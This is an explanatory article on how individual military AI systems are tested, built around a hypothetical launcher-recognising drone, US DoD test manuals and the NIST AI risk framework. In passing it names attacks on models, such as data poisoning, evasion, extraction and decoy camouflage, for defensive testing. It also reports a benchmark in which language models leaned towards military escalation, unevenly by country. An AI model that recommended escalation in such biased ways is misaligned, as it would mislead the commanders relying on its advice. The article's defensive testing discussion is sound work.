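# Test and Evaluation of Individual Military AI Systems and the Limits of Organisational Risk Frameworks

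## What does it mean to test and evaluate a military AI system?

Test and evaluation means finding out how a particular piece of military equipment behaves and judging whether that behaviour is good enough for its purpose. Armed forces do this for rifles, aircraft and radios, and now for systems that contain artificial intelligence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, guidance last updated in January 2026, describes the process as the "disciplined collection and analysis of evidence" about systems, to understand and improve them and make sure they are safe and fit for purpose.

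A test concerns one system in one configuration, whereas an organisational AI risk framework sets out how a company, ministry or agency should govern and manage AI risk across everything it runs. An organisation can follow such a framework closely and still not know whether a given piece of software can find a missile launcher under a camouflage net.

Some of the most detailed public rules on testing and evaluating military AI come from the US Department of Defense. The department also calls itself the Department of War, following a 2025 executive order, but Vincent (2026) notes in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that a formal name change needs an act of Congress.

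### A hypothetical vehicle recogniser

In a hypothetical example, a small reconnaissance drone carries a camera and an AI model that detects vehicles in the video. When a vehicle resembles a mobile missile launcher, the software draws a box around it on a ground station screen and adds a confidence score. A human analyst looks at the box and decides whether to report a sighting.

The drone is unarmed, but the analyst's report may lead to a strike. If the software marks a fuel tanker as a launcher and the analyst agrees, a strike may kill people needlessly. If the software misses a launcher, the launcher may fire.

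### Measuring, judging and deciding

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three acts that people often treat as one. Testing generates data about how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation judges those data against stated criteria. The third act is deciding whether to field the system. An authority, typically outside the test organisation, makes that decision by weighing the evaluation alongside operational need, cost and schedule.

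Suppose testers fly the drone over 40 launchers hidden among other vehicles, and the software marks 31 of them. The test produces this result, and the evaluation compares it with a threshold, the lowest acceptable value. If the threshold is 80%, then 31 out of 40, or 77.5%, falls just short, though statisticians would have to judge whether 40 launchers are enough to settle so narrow a miss. A senior acquisition official then decides what to do, and may accept the shortfall because the troops have nothing better, or reject a system that passed because it costs too much. Keeping this decision separate from the evaluation protects the evidence, because testers who were also responsible for the schedule would have a reason to treat 77.5% as close enough.

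Verification and validation are related to test and evaluation, and the terms cause some confusion because their meanings vary. In general engineering, verification checks whether a product matches its specification, and validation checks whether it serves its intended use. A recogniser that meets a specification for clear daylight passes verification, but it fails validation if the unit using it mostly flies at dusk. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the general US rule on operational and live-fire testing, defines the terms more narrowly, for models and simulations. Under that rule, verification compares a simulation with its developer's description, and validation compares it with the real world. Machine-learning engineers use "validation data" to mean the data on which they tune a model.

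All this work serves the broader goal of assurance, which means justified confidence in the system as fielded. Engineers usually justify that confidence in an assurance case, a structured argument from the evidence.

### Developmental, operational and live-fire testing

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the main kinds of military testing. One kind is developmental testing, which contractors and the government both carry out to get feedback on the design before initial production or deployment. For the drone, engineers might run the model on stored images, then compress it to fit the drone's small processor and check that it still works.

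The government is responsible for operational testing, which comes before full-rate production or deployment. It tests whether the system can do its mission in realistic conditions with the people who will use it. In such a test, Army analysts with ordinary training would work a full shift on live video while an opposing unit hid its launchers and jammed the radio link. The developer's engineers could not sit beside them and help, because the Department of Defense's instruction allows contractor staff to take part in an operational test only to the extent that they would also operate, maintain or support the system in real deployments.

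Live-fire testing is also a government task. Testers attack a system configured for combat to see whether it survives, or fire a weapon at realistic targets to see what it does to them. The instruction counts cyberattacks, lasers and high-power microwaves among the threats, as well as shells and missiles. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which applies the instruction to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, adds attacks such as data poisoning (tampering with the data used to train or test a model) and evasion (deceiving the model in use). Live-fire testing of the drone could therefore include painting trucks with patterns meant to mislead its model.

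Aircraft traditionally went through developmental testing and then operational testing. A system that failed at either stage went back a step, to its engineers or to developmental testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of an advisory report on the US Air Force, found that processes with this clear division had worked well for most weapon systems over 70 years but fail for AI and software, which developers keep revising. Integrated testing, in which developmental and operational testers plan together and share data, makes the division less strict and can reveal faults while they are still cheap to fix.

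US operational and live-fire testing judges four qualities, as far as each applies to the system in question.

| Quality | Meaning in the US instruction | A question about the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Operational effectiveness | How well a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions in contested conditions | Does a unit with the recogniser find launchers that it would otherwise miss? |
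| Operational suitability | How well forces can deploy the system and keep it going in the field, including its reliability, maintenance, safety, training and human interface | Can an ordinary crew keep it flying through a dusty week? |
| Survivability | How well the system and its users survive an attack and resume the mission | Does the recogniser work again after jamming or a cyberattack? |
| Lethality | How well an offensive weapon or tool can deny, disrupt, degrade or destroy its target | None, since the drone carries no weapon |

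Effectiveness in this sense is a property of the unit, not the software. A recogniser with excellent test scores does not make the unit more effective if its analysts have learned to ignore the boxes the software draws.

### Who does what

The developer, usually a contractor, builds the drone, trains the model and runs the earliest tests. A government programme manager runs the acquisition and answers for its cost, schedule and performance. The manager must also pay for the testing and leave time to fix the problems it reveals, so their incentives are mixed.

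Each US military department has an operational test agency that is responsible for operational tests, is independent of the programme and reports directly to the head of the service. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an independent Pentagon official above these agencies, approves the operational test plans of major programmes, monitors the tests and reports on them separately, while the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing. The Director covers only programmes on an oversight list, and a small drone programme might never be included. The list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

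The decision to produce or field the system falls to yet another official, whom the US rules call the milestone decision authority.

### Model, system, autonomous system, agent

A tester has to know the test article, which is the exact version of the component or system under test. With AI, it is easy to be vague about this. The AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs; in the example, it turns video frames into boxes with scores. The AI-enabled system is everything that goes to the field: the model, the camera, the airframe, the radio link, the screen and the people operating it. Testers who test only the model learn little about how a blurred lens or a tired analyst would affect the system.

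The Department of Defense defines an autonomous system as one with the authority to make decisions without human intervention. The drone would become autonomous in one respect if it could leave its planned route to follow a suspected launcher without human approval. Autonomy does not require a learned model, because hand-written rules can also steer an aircraft, and many AI-enabled systems are not autonomous because they only advise people. The department covers the two in separate guidebooks. It published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025 and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* in September 2025.

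An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own tools and information sources. Richard and colleagues describe it as a model plus the surrounding software that gives it memory, tools and a control loop. The recogniser, by contrast, takes in a frame, outputs boxes and retains nothing. An agent ordered to locate a missile battery might decide to search satellite images and radar records, then draft a report. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a capability in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders.

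### Why reading the code is not enough

In conventional software, a programmer writes the decision rule and a reviewer can read it. A learned model gets its logic from patterns in its training data. An image recogniser runs much the same code whether it is trained to detect launchers or cats. The difference is in a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and no reviewer can pick out the ones that represent a launcher. Testers therefore have to run the model on selected inputs and observe its outputs, which always leaves some inputs untested.

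For many machines, testers can use theory to estimate performance between the conditions they have tested. An engineer who has measured the forces on a wing at 300 and at 400 knots can work out a good estimate for 350. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, an undated web page from the Department of Defense's developmental test office, explains that this is difficult for machine learning because small changes in the input often cause chaotic changes in the output, and no underlying theory lets testers interpolate between the points they have tried. A recogniser may well get worse gradually as fog thickens, but testers have to check this rather than assume it.

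Performance also depends on how closely the conditions of use match those in the training data. If every launcher in the training images stood on a concrete pad, the model may have learned to look for concrete. It would then do well on similar images and badly on launchers in a forest. Engineers call a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use a distribution shift. The National Academies consider it certain that fielded models will meet conditions missing from their training data and behave unexpectedly, and they warn that a mislabelled object could inform a targeting decision. Training also involves chance. Two runs on identical data can produce different models, so a test result applies only to the version tested.

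### Data and measures

The Department of Defense's manual distinguishes four sets of data. Suppose the drone's developer has 10,000 labelled images from summer flights over desert.

- Training data teach the model its patterns. The developer uses 7,000 of the images for this.
- Validation data help the developer tune the model, for instance by choosing between two designs. They come from the same population as the training data, here another 1,500 images.
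- Test data measure the finished model. The developer keeps back the last 1,500 images for this purpose and shares them with the government's testers.
- Independent test data share no item with the other sets, and the testers withhold them from the developer. The test agency might collect 2,000 images of its own, some over desert and some over snow, with camouflage and decoys.

A high score on the developer's test data shows that the model can handle more data from the desert in summer. The independent data give a first indication of how well it performs in other conditions.

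The usual measures all come from counting correct and incorrect answers. Say the drone films 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them launchers, with these results:

| | Marked as launcher | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Other vehicles | 20 | 930 | 950 |

Precision is the share of marked vehicles that are launchers, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. The analyst can use it to judge how far to trust a box. Recall is the share of real launchers that the software marks, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate, which is not in the manual's glossary, is the share of other vehicles that the software wrongly marks, here 20 out of 950, or about 2%. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, here 97%. It is the least useful of the four because software that never marked anything would still score 95%.

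These measures trade off against each other. If the developer lowers the confidence score at which a box appears, recall rises or stays the same, but the analyst usually gets more false alarms.

Precision also depends on how common launchers are. If an analyst uses the same software in a region where only 5 vehicles in 1,000 are launchers, and its recall and false-positive rate stay the same, it finds 4 launchers and wrongly marks about 21 other vehicles. Precision drops from 67% to 16%, and the analyst has to dismiss about five false alarms for every launcher it finds.

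### What a tester would have to find out

A tester's list for the drone would include much more than precision and recall. It would also have to refer to an operating envelope, the stated range of conditions, tasks and threats within which the drone is meant to work.

- At what distances and angles, and in what light and weather, does the recogniser find launchers? Where in the envelope does it start to miss them?
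- Which other objects does it mark? Fuel tankers, cranes and inflatable decoys are obvious candidates.
- How easily can an enemy fool it with nets, paint or tampered data?
- Does the compressed model on the drone perform as well as the original on the developer's computers?
- How long does a box take to reach the screen, and will the launcher still be there?
- Do analysts catch the software's mistakes, or do they come to approve whatever it marks?
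- Can they tell when the drone has left its operating envelope?
- What happens to the mission when the radio link or the camera fails?
- Does an analyst with the recogniser find more launchers, or find them sooner, than an analyst with the video alone?
- After fielding, how would the unit notice that performance had slipped, and what change to the model or its surroundings would call for a new test?

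## Why does an organisational risk framework not tell a tester what to test?

The best-known AI risk frameworks leave most decisions about a test to the organisation that uses them, largely because of their wording and the kind of evidence needed to meet them.

### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, released its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023, after Congress had directed it to write one. The framework is voluntary and is meant to suit organisations of every size in every sector. It divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions, with 72 numbered items between them.

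- Govern concerns the organisation itself: its policies, roles, training and culture, and its inventory of AI systems.
- Map sets out the context of a system, including its purpose, its users, its known limits and the amount of risk the organisation will tolerate.
- Measure covers testing, evaluation and monitoring.
- Manage covers what to do with the results, such as whether to deploy the system, which risks to treat first and how to switch the system off if it stops working as intended.

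Govern applies across the whole organisation, but users can apply the other three functions to a single system, according to NIST. A programme office could therefore work through Measure for the drone alone.

Five of the Measure items bear most directly on a tester's job. The wording below comes from NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023).

| Item | NIST's wording, in part | What the organisation still has to decide |
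|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.1 | The testers' datasets, metrics and tools "are documented" | Which test sets and which metrics |
| Measure 2.3 | Criteria for performance or assurance "are measured qualitatively or quantitatively and demonstrated for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" | Which criteria, and how similar the conditions must be |
| Measure 2.5 | The organisation has shown the system "to be valid and reliable" | Valid for which use, and how reliable |
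| Measure 2.6 | The remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance, and it can fail safely" | How much risk is tolerable, and what a safe failure looks like |
| Measure 2.7 | Security and resilience "are evaluated and documented" | Which attacks to try, and how many may succeed |

NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggested actions for each item. The part on testing, *Measure*, comes much closer to a test plan. For Measure 2.3, NIST suggests measuring false-positive and false-negative rates and the delay before each output, testing in conditions not optimised for the system, and recording how the test setting differed from the real one. For Measure 2.5, it suggests defining the operating conditions and reporting confidence intervals, and for Measure 2.7, red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker. A tester could use these suggestions as the headings of a test plan, but none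 of them includes a number, and NIST leaves some of the hardest choices as questions for the reader, such as how much drift from baseline performance is acceptable.

Organisations largely judge for themselves whether they have satisfied the framework. NIST states that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist", and users may adopt only some of them.

NIST is now revising version 1.0. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, which would leave the five items above intact. The project's web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, records that NIST also released a concept note in April 2026 for a supplement on critical infrastructure. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), showed no revised framework when the agency last modified it on 30 September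 2026.

### ISO/IEC 42001, the Pentagon's principles and GAO's framework

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to run its AI work. *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025), an article in the national-security publication Lawfare, describes such standards as voluntary and applicable to organisations in high-stakes fields, including defence. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against the standard, but the certificate covers the management system, not the behaviour of any product. Under one of the standard's controls, the organisation itself defines how it will verify and validate its AI systems, and by what criteria, so a drone maker that wrote weak criteria and followed them might well pass the audit.

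In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted its own five ethical principles for AI, which are that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The reliability principle is the most closely related to testing. Under it, each AI capability should have explicit, well-defined uses, and the department should test whether the capability is safe, secure and effective in those uses.

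GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on how the department applies these principles, describes what followed. A 2021 memorandum set six priority areas, and a 2022 plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, listed 64 lines of effort and assigned them to offices across the department. Officials told GAO that one of the first lines the military services and defence agencies completed was to appoint people to lead the work. That was a sensible first step, but it provides no evidence about any recogniser.

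The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, which became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, released its Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. ExecutiveGov's *CDAO Introduces Toolkit for AI Ethical Compliance* (2023) reports that CDAO staff drew on worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. CDAO's *US Dept Defense Responsible Artificial Intelligence Toolkit* describes assessments and tools that a team can tailor to its project, and records that track how well the project matches the ethical principles. CDAO, which still labels the toolkit a minimum viable product, says programme managers, developers, lawyers and end users can work through it together to check that a product meets its performance goals and stays within its risk tolerance. Each project has to set those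 goals and that tolerance itself, because a toolkit for the whole department cannot contain the right figures for a particular drone.

GAO also has an AI accountability framework, which it summarises as key practices for federal agencies, from the design of an AI system through to continuous monitoring. The practices fall under four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. GAO closed a recommendation about the Pentagon's AI strategy as implemented after the CDAO issued a new strategy in November 2023 that included the four principles. The new document was reasonable evidence for a recommendation about strategy, but it would be no evidence that the drone works.

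### The other Risk Management Framework

When defence staff say "the RMF", they usually mean the older Risk Management Framework for cybersecurity. Under that framework, an official reviews the security controls of an individual IT system and decides whether to authorise it to operate. NIST refers readers of the AI framework to the older one for security guidance, which makes the two easier to confuse.

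The cybersecurity framework covers individual systems, but a security authorisation is narrow in scope. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, describe performance testing, safety evaluation, cybersecurity authorisation and ethics review as Pentagon processes that traditionally run separately, each with its own criteria. They warn that penetration testers may look for familiar software weaknesses without checking whether a slightly altered input could make the model misclassify what the camera films. A safety board may likewise approve the mechanical parts and overlook the same vulnerability. The drone could have an encrypted radio link, well-managed user accounts and a valid authorisation, and still mark every fuel tanker as a launcher.

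### From a framework sentence to a test requirement

Measure 2.3 is the closest to a test requirement, because it concerns performance in conditions similar to real use. A tester has to make eight decisions to turn it into a requirement for the drone. The figures here are illustrative, and a real programme would derive its thresholds from the mission.

| Item | Nearest NIST text | Requirement for the drone |
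|---|---|---|
| Configuration | "The AI system", without a version | Model version 4.2, compressed for the drone's processor, with the production camera, radio link and ground screen, and no changes during the test |
| Conditions | Conditions similar to the deployment setting | Distances of 1,000 to 3,000 metres, by day and at dusk, over desert and snow, with half the launchers under nets, inflatable decoys among the other objects and intermittent jamming |
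| Measure | Performance criteria; the Playbook mentions error rates | Recall, counting a launcher as found if a box reaches the analyst's screen within 10 seconds, and the false-positive rate |
| Threshold | The Playbook advises defining acceptable limits | Recall of at least 80% and a false-positive rate of at most 3% |
| Confidence level | The Playbook mentions confidence intervals, but no level | 90% for each measure |
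| Sample | Test sets representative of expected use | 100 sightings of launchers and 1,000 of other vehicles and decoys, in a mix of conditions that the testers fix beforehand |
| Independence of data | Measure 1.3 brings in assessors who did not develop the system | The testers stage and film every sighting at sites the developer has never used, and withhold the footage |
| Decision rule | Manage 1.1 has the organisation determine whether the system achieves its purpose | Pass if the software marks at least 86 of the 100 launchers and at most 22 of the 1,000 other objects; otherwise fail |

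The pass mark is 86 launchers out of 100, although the threshold is 80%, because testers have to allow for luck. A recogniser with a true recall of exactly 80% would find 86 or more about 8% of the time, which is within the 10% risk of a wrong pass that a 90% confidence level permits. With a pass mark of 85, the chance of a wrong pass would be about 13%. A recogniser with a true recall of 90% would reach 86 about 93% of the time. For the same reason, the limit on false alarms is 22, although 3% of 1,000 is 30. These calculations assume that the sightings are independent, so a hundred frames of one parked launcher would not count as a hundred sightings.

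The requirement has to include the false-positive rate because software that drew a box around every vehicle would have perfect recall. The decision rule covers only the evaluation. In Manage 1.1, NIST combines the judgement made in the evaluation with the decision to deploy, but the US military keeps the two separate.

A developer could satisfy Measure 2.3 with a far less demanding test. Suppose its engineers fly the drone over five launchers at a desert range on a clear afternoon, ask two analysts whether the boxes helped, and file a report. The range resembles one of the places where the drone will operate, NIST accepts qualitative measures, and the report documents them. An assessor who knew the Playbook would probably find this evidence weak, but would have no figure to justify rejecting it. Both tests satisfy the measure, but the recogniser could fail only the more demanding one, because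 the other has no pass mark.

### Where the gap comes from

One reason is that these frameworks grew out of risk management, which is concerned with organisations. ISO 31000, the general international standard on the subject, defines risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk", and NIST quotes this definition. An assessor who starts from it looks for policies, roles and procedures. This explanation fits ISO/IEC 42001, the Govern function and the Pentagon's 64 lines of effort well, but it fits the Measure function and the Responsible AI Toolkit less well, since a team can apply either to one system.

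The process that Kapusta and colleagues propose suggests that a framework's generality matters more than its focus on organisations. They know defence testing, and work for the Pentagon's AI office, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Their process applies to one military AI system at a time. Developers build an assurance case for the system and seek its acceptance from the people with a stake in it. But the process is written to suit many different systems, and they note that it "does not prescribe any system-specific criteria". They leave the test methods and the acceptable levels of performance and risk to developers and their organisations, so a tester could not take a pass mark from the document.

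NIST's framework has to be even more general. NIST's examples of its users include a bank that checks new customers with facial recognition and a city government with a collection of AI tools. GAO says the Pentagon alone had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and those GAO examined included automatic target recognition and AI agents. An error rate that would be excellent for finding launchers under nets might be far too high for checking a bank customer's identity. Any number that NIST wrote into Measure 2.3 would be wrong for most of the framework's users.

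NIST's framework also "does not prescribe risk tolerance" but leaves it to the user, because the acceptable level depends on the application, the law and the organisation's priorities. NIST likewise leaves the precise thresholds for each measure to human judgement. For example, a unit under missile attack may accept many false alarms from the drone in return for finding more launchers, while a unit monitoring a ceasefire may not. NIST acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people have not settled what risk they will tolerate.

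Enemies are a harder case, because the civilian frameworks do cover attacks. NIST lists adversarial examples (inputs altered to deceive a model) and data poisoning among the common security concerns, and the Playbook recommends red-teaming. But NIST treats attacks mainly as a security problem that may arise in otherwise normal use. In war, the enemy creates many of the normal conditions. The crew will hide the launcher under nets, set out decoys, and change both once they learn what the drone can detect. "Conditions similar to deployment" then include an intelligent opponent, and someone has to decide how skilled and well equipped that opponent is. NIST (2026) covers attacks in more detail in a separate draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, released on 9 November. The taxonomy gives testers a shared vocabulary, but they still have to choose which attacks to try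 on a drone and with what equipment.

NIST's definition of safety also suits civilian systems better than military ones. The definition, taken from an international standard, is that a system should not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. A targeting aid is meant to help its users endanger some people and property, so a military tester has to specify whom and what the system must not endanger.

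The last reason is that a record of a poor result can satisfy many of the framework's items as well as a record of a good one. Ten of the 13 items under Measure 2, the category on evaluating AI systems, include the word "documented". Testers do need good documentation, since nobody can repeat or audit a test without it. Measure 2.5 and Measure 2.6 are stricter, because the organisation has to demonstrate that the system is valid, reliable and safe, but the organisation chooses the limits that the system has to meet.

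### Does military AI need its own testing?

Callahan, a deployment strategist at the AI company Scale AI and a former US Army soldier, argues that the practical question is whether anyone can prove that "this specific AI system, in this specific context" performs its task in line with the military's legal obligations. The broader question of whether AI deserves trust is, on this view, too vague for a test to settle. Callahan gives the example of a surveillance system that monitors a convoy of identical pickup trucks, a type that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. Near-perfect accuracy in a clean test environment would reveal little about such a system, so testers would have to try it on thousands of similarly ambiguous scenes.

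Callahan makes three proposals. Testers should use benchmarks specific to the domain, because a system for maritime targeting needs different scenarios and data from one that helps plan operations in a dense city. Specialised red teams should try to trick systems into breaking the law of armed conflict or other military guidance. Testing should also continue after fielding, using new data from operations and exercises, because enemies change their tactics.

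The article's main evidence is a benchmark that Scale AI built with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. It tested leading language models on foreign-policy scenarios written by experts. The models often leaned towards escalation, and were more likely to recommend it when advising the United States or the United Kingdom than when advising China, Russia or India. This supports the claim that a model's behaviour depends on context and that a general test can therefore miss faults that matter in a particular use. It is weaker evidence about fielded systems, because the researchers used written scenarios without commanders, staff or live data. Scale AI also develops such benchmarks, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

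Callahan proposes adapting industry practice in AI governance and mentions ISO/IEC 42001 with approval, so the article does not present military testing as an alternative to governance frameworks. It also does not set a test requirement, because Callahan writes that the convoy system should distinguish military from civilian vehicles "with an extremely high degree of confidence" but gives no figure, sample size or decision rule. An article for a general readership could hardly specify these, for much the same reason that NIST could not.

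The frameworks were not meant to be test plans. NIST calls the Playbook "neither a checklist nor set of steps" to follow in full, and invites organisations to borrow as many or as few suggestions as they find useful. The AI framework directs organisations to follow any existing rules for their sector on risk criteria and tolerance. The lack of a test plan is therefore not a fault in NIST's work, but it means that a contractor's statement that it follows the framework is not a test result, and a programme manager should not accept it as one.

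Another reply is that profiles, which adapt the general framework to one technology or sector, can fill in the detail. NIST published one for generative AI in July 2024 and is preparing one for critical infrastructure. Regulators also write their own documents. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, published a framework for judging how banks use AI. It includes a section on testing and a method for sorting uses into tiers of risk.

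This reply is partly right. A profile for military image recognition could require testers to report recall separately for each distance and type of camouflage, to include decoys, and to collect their own data. Those requirements would fill in much of the conditions, measure and independence rows of the crosswalk, and would rule out the afternoon test at the desert range. The profile could also set a default confidence level, but it could not name the version under test, and it could set a threshold only by assuming a mission. A profile can also keep the focus on the organisation, as the OCC's document does because its readers are examiners who assess banks.

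The last reply, that good tests depend on things only an organisation can provide, holds up best. Most of the right-hand column of the crosswalk is beyond a tester working alone. The contract has to give the government each version of the model and the right to test it on data the developer has not seen. The test agency needs a range with launchers and decoys to film, staff who can calculate a pass mark, and enough authority to report a failure when the schedule is tight. NIST's Govern function covers much of this, including clear responsibilities, training and practices that enable testing. The Playbook adds that organisations should check whether their testers have enough independence and resources.

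There is evidence that US agencies fall short here. GAO found in October 2026 that the CDAO faces workforce challenges in its responsible AI work. Six months earlier, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reviewed 13 federal AI purchases, some of them by the Pentagon, and found that key agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from them. According to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*, this makes it harder for the agencies to reuse good contract terms and improve their testing.

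A well-run test agency still has to make the eight decisions, and would have to make them again for its next system. But if the programme office never bought access to the model, the agency cannot run the drone test, even with a carefully written requirement.

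## What do US rules require of an individual system?

US defence rules bring a tester much closer to a test plan than the civilian frameworks do. They require each programme to write down how it will test its own system, withhold some of the test data from the developer, and have an official approve the plan, but they do not set a pass mark.

The most detailed of these rules is *DoD Manual 5000.101* (the AI manual), which the Department of Defense issued on 9 December 2024 for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department also issued *DoD Manual 5000.100* (the planning manual) that day, which covers the test strategy that every programme must write, whether or not its system contains AI.

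Both manuals apply throughout the department. For a programme on the oversight list, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the strategy before operational testing can start. For any other programme, the milestone decision authority approves it. The official who decides whether to field a small drone would therefore also decide how thoroughly testers have to examine it.

### Who may see which data

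The developer may see all of the AI manual's four datasets except the independent test data. The testers may see all four, because the programme manager must give them the training and validation data and the trained models.

Seeing the developer's data helps testers design a harder test. If they looked through the drone's 7,000 training images and noticed that every launcher stood on concrete, they could film launchers in a forest for the independent set. But they may not use the training images to evaluate operational performance.

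The independent data must represent operations and use existing scenarios, such as those the department uses for defence planning. They must include both examples like those in the training data and new kinds, and allow for false or faulty inputs. The images may be real, synthetic or both, but the test plan must identify which are which.

The manual also encourages testers to enlarge the independent set over time. This is useful because every failed test gives the developer some hint of what the withheld images contain.

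The programme manager and the test organisations appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test datasets. The manual does not specify who may fill this role or how independent of the programme manager the agent must be. Its wording on access to the data is also slightly inconsistent. One paragraph has developers and testers share the test data, while another has the testers withhold "the test datasets", presumably the independent ones.

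### The model alone, then the model in the system

Operational and live-fire testing must cover the AI model, but the manual leaves most of the details optional. Testers may examine the model and its learning algorithm as a separate component, track its performance during training, and relate its abilities to the requirements for the whole system. Developers may repeat the training until the model reaches the required performance. Planners must, however, account for randomness in training.

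For the integrated system, testers must evaluate how the model interacts with the other components, its operators and the system as a whole. They must run the model through operational test cases, consider whether compression has changed it, and assess the consequences of its errors. They must also look for emergent behaviour, which is unprogrammed behaviour that arises when components interact.

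When a system contains several models, the strategy must consider each one and their combined results. If one model on the drone sharpened the video and another detected launchers, the first might smooth away details that the second needed. Testing the two separately could easily miss this.

### What goes into the test strategy

The AI manual lists 11 things that a strategy must include or take into account. These matter most for the drone:

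- Data cards, which explain how the developer collected, labelled and processed each dataset. A card might reveal that all the images came from summer flights over desert.
- Model cards, which give the model's intended uses, its limitations and its measured performance in relevant conditions.
- Metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and an account of how the programme will derive others to suit its mission.
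- Simulation, especially for rare or dangerous conditions, and a plan for checking that the simulations are sound.
- A strategy for evaluating how well the operators and the AI work together.
- A strategy for assessing safety where the AI performs critical functions.
- A monitoring plan to identify changes in the design or surroundings that may call for new tests.

The strategy must also show how the system meets the Pentagon's ethical principles, for which the manual refers to the Responsible AI Toolkit.

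The planning manual adds a chart called the integrated decision support key. It links each programme decision to the measures and criteria the system must meet first, and to the tests that will supply the data. For the drone, one row might link the decision to begin full production to recall, the false-positive rate and a two-week trial with an Army unit.

Two risk assessments help set the amount of testing. The first covers how much independent testing each decision needs and how much data can come from earlier tests, based on factors such as the system's complexity, the harm a failure could do and the realism of the test environments. The second looks for the system's vulnerabilities, given the mission, the terrain and the enemy.

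A programme can therefore argue for a smaller operational test if the contractor's own tests were good. DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a question-and-answer web page about the 2024 rules, says that contractor data can count towards an operational assessment if DOT&E validates them as representative, but warns that contractor tests often lack operational realism.

### Attacks on the AI

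Live-fire testing must include techniques for defeating AI. The AI manual lists data poisoning, evasion, extraction and interrogation, which means querying a system to get information out of it. Testers must consider the data, the model and the sensors as possible points of attack. An enemy might corrupt the drone's training images, copy its model from a crashed aircraft or dazzle its camera.

One of these requirements is hard to apply because the manual's glossary defines "extraction" as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, which describes much ordinary machine learning. Security researchers usually use the word for an attack in which someone copies a model or recovers its training data. A test team would have to assume that the requirement refers to the attack.

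Neither manual specifies how strong the attacks should be or how many may succeed. The planning manual has each programme describe and justify the threats that testers will use, with reference to intelligence reports. This seems sensible, since enemy decoys will change faster than a Pentagon manual. But the quality of the attack test then depends heavily on the intelligence and on who reviews the justification.

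### Getting access through the contract

A test agency can do little of this without the developer's cooperation. The AI manual makes the programme manager responsible for giving testers access to the training data, its metadata and the model's technical specifications. Test organisations help the manager prepare contracts that cover:

- the developer's computing environment
- the training and validation data
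- the model's architecture and trained parameters
- the training methods, in enough detail for testers to evaluate the developer's performance results
- documents on safety and on software and hardware assurance.

Under the planning manual, the programme includes an early version of its strategy in the request for proposals, so companies know before they bid what they will have to hand over. The contract must let testers see the contractor's test plans before testing begins, observe the tests, and obtain the resulting data and reports. It must also require the contractor to provide the results of algorithm evaluations and data cards for the training data.

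The timing matters because the government has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. Once a company has won the contract, it could charge a high price for its training data or refuse to supply the data.

### What the manuals leave open

The AI manual excludes reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards), generative AI and "other advanced types of AI". It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because test procedures are most mature in that area. The department intends to update the manual when procedures for the other types mature.

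The drone's recogniser is within the AI manual's scope, but a language model that drafts intelligence reports is not, and the AI agents in the Pentagon's Agent Network probably are not either. Such systems still need a test strategy under the planning manual, but they do not have to follow the AI manual's rules on datasets, model tests or attacks. The manual still tells planners to account for hallucinations, a fault mainly of generative models.

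Even for the recogniser, the two manuals settle few of the eight decisions in the drone's test requirement.

| Decision | What the manuals require | What the programme still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A description of the configuration under test, and a record of data and model versions | Which version to test |
| Conditions | Evidence across the full range of operations, and a justified choice of threats | Which distances, light, terrain and decoys to include |
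| Measure | Accuracy, precision, recall and measures specific to the mission | Which measures decide the result |
| Threshold | The performance requirements set by the user | The figures |
| Confidence level | A statement of confidence "where appropriate" | Whether to state it, and the level |
| Sample | A description of the sample size | The number of sightings |
| Independence of data | No items in common with the developer's sets, and no access for the developer | Where to film, and how far the images should differ from the training data |
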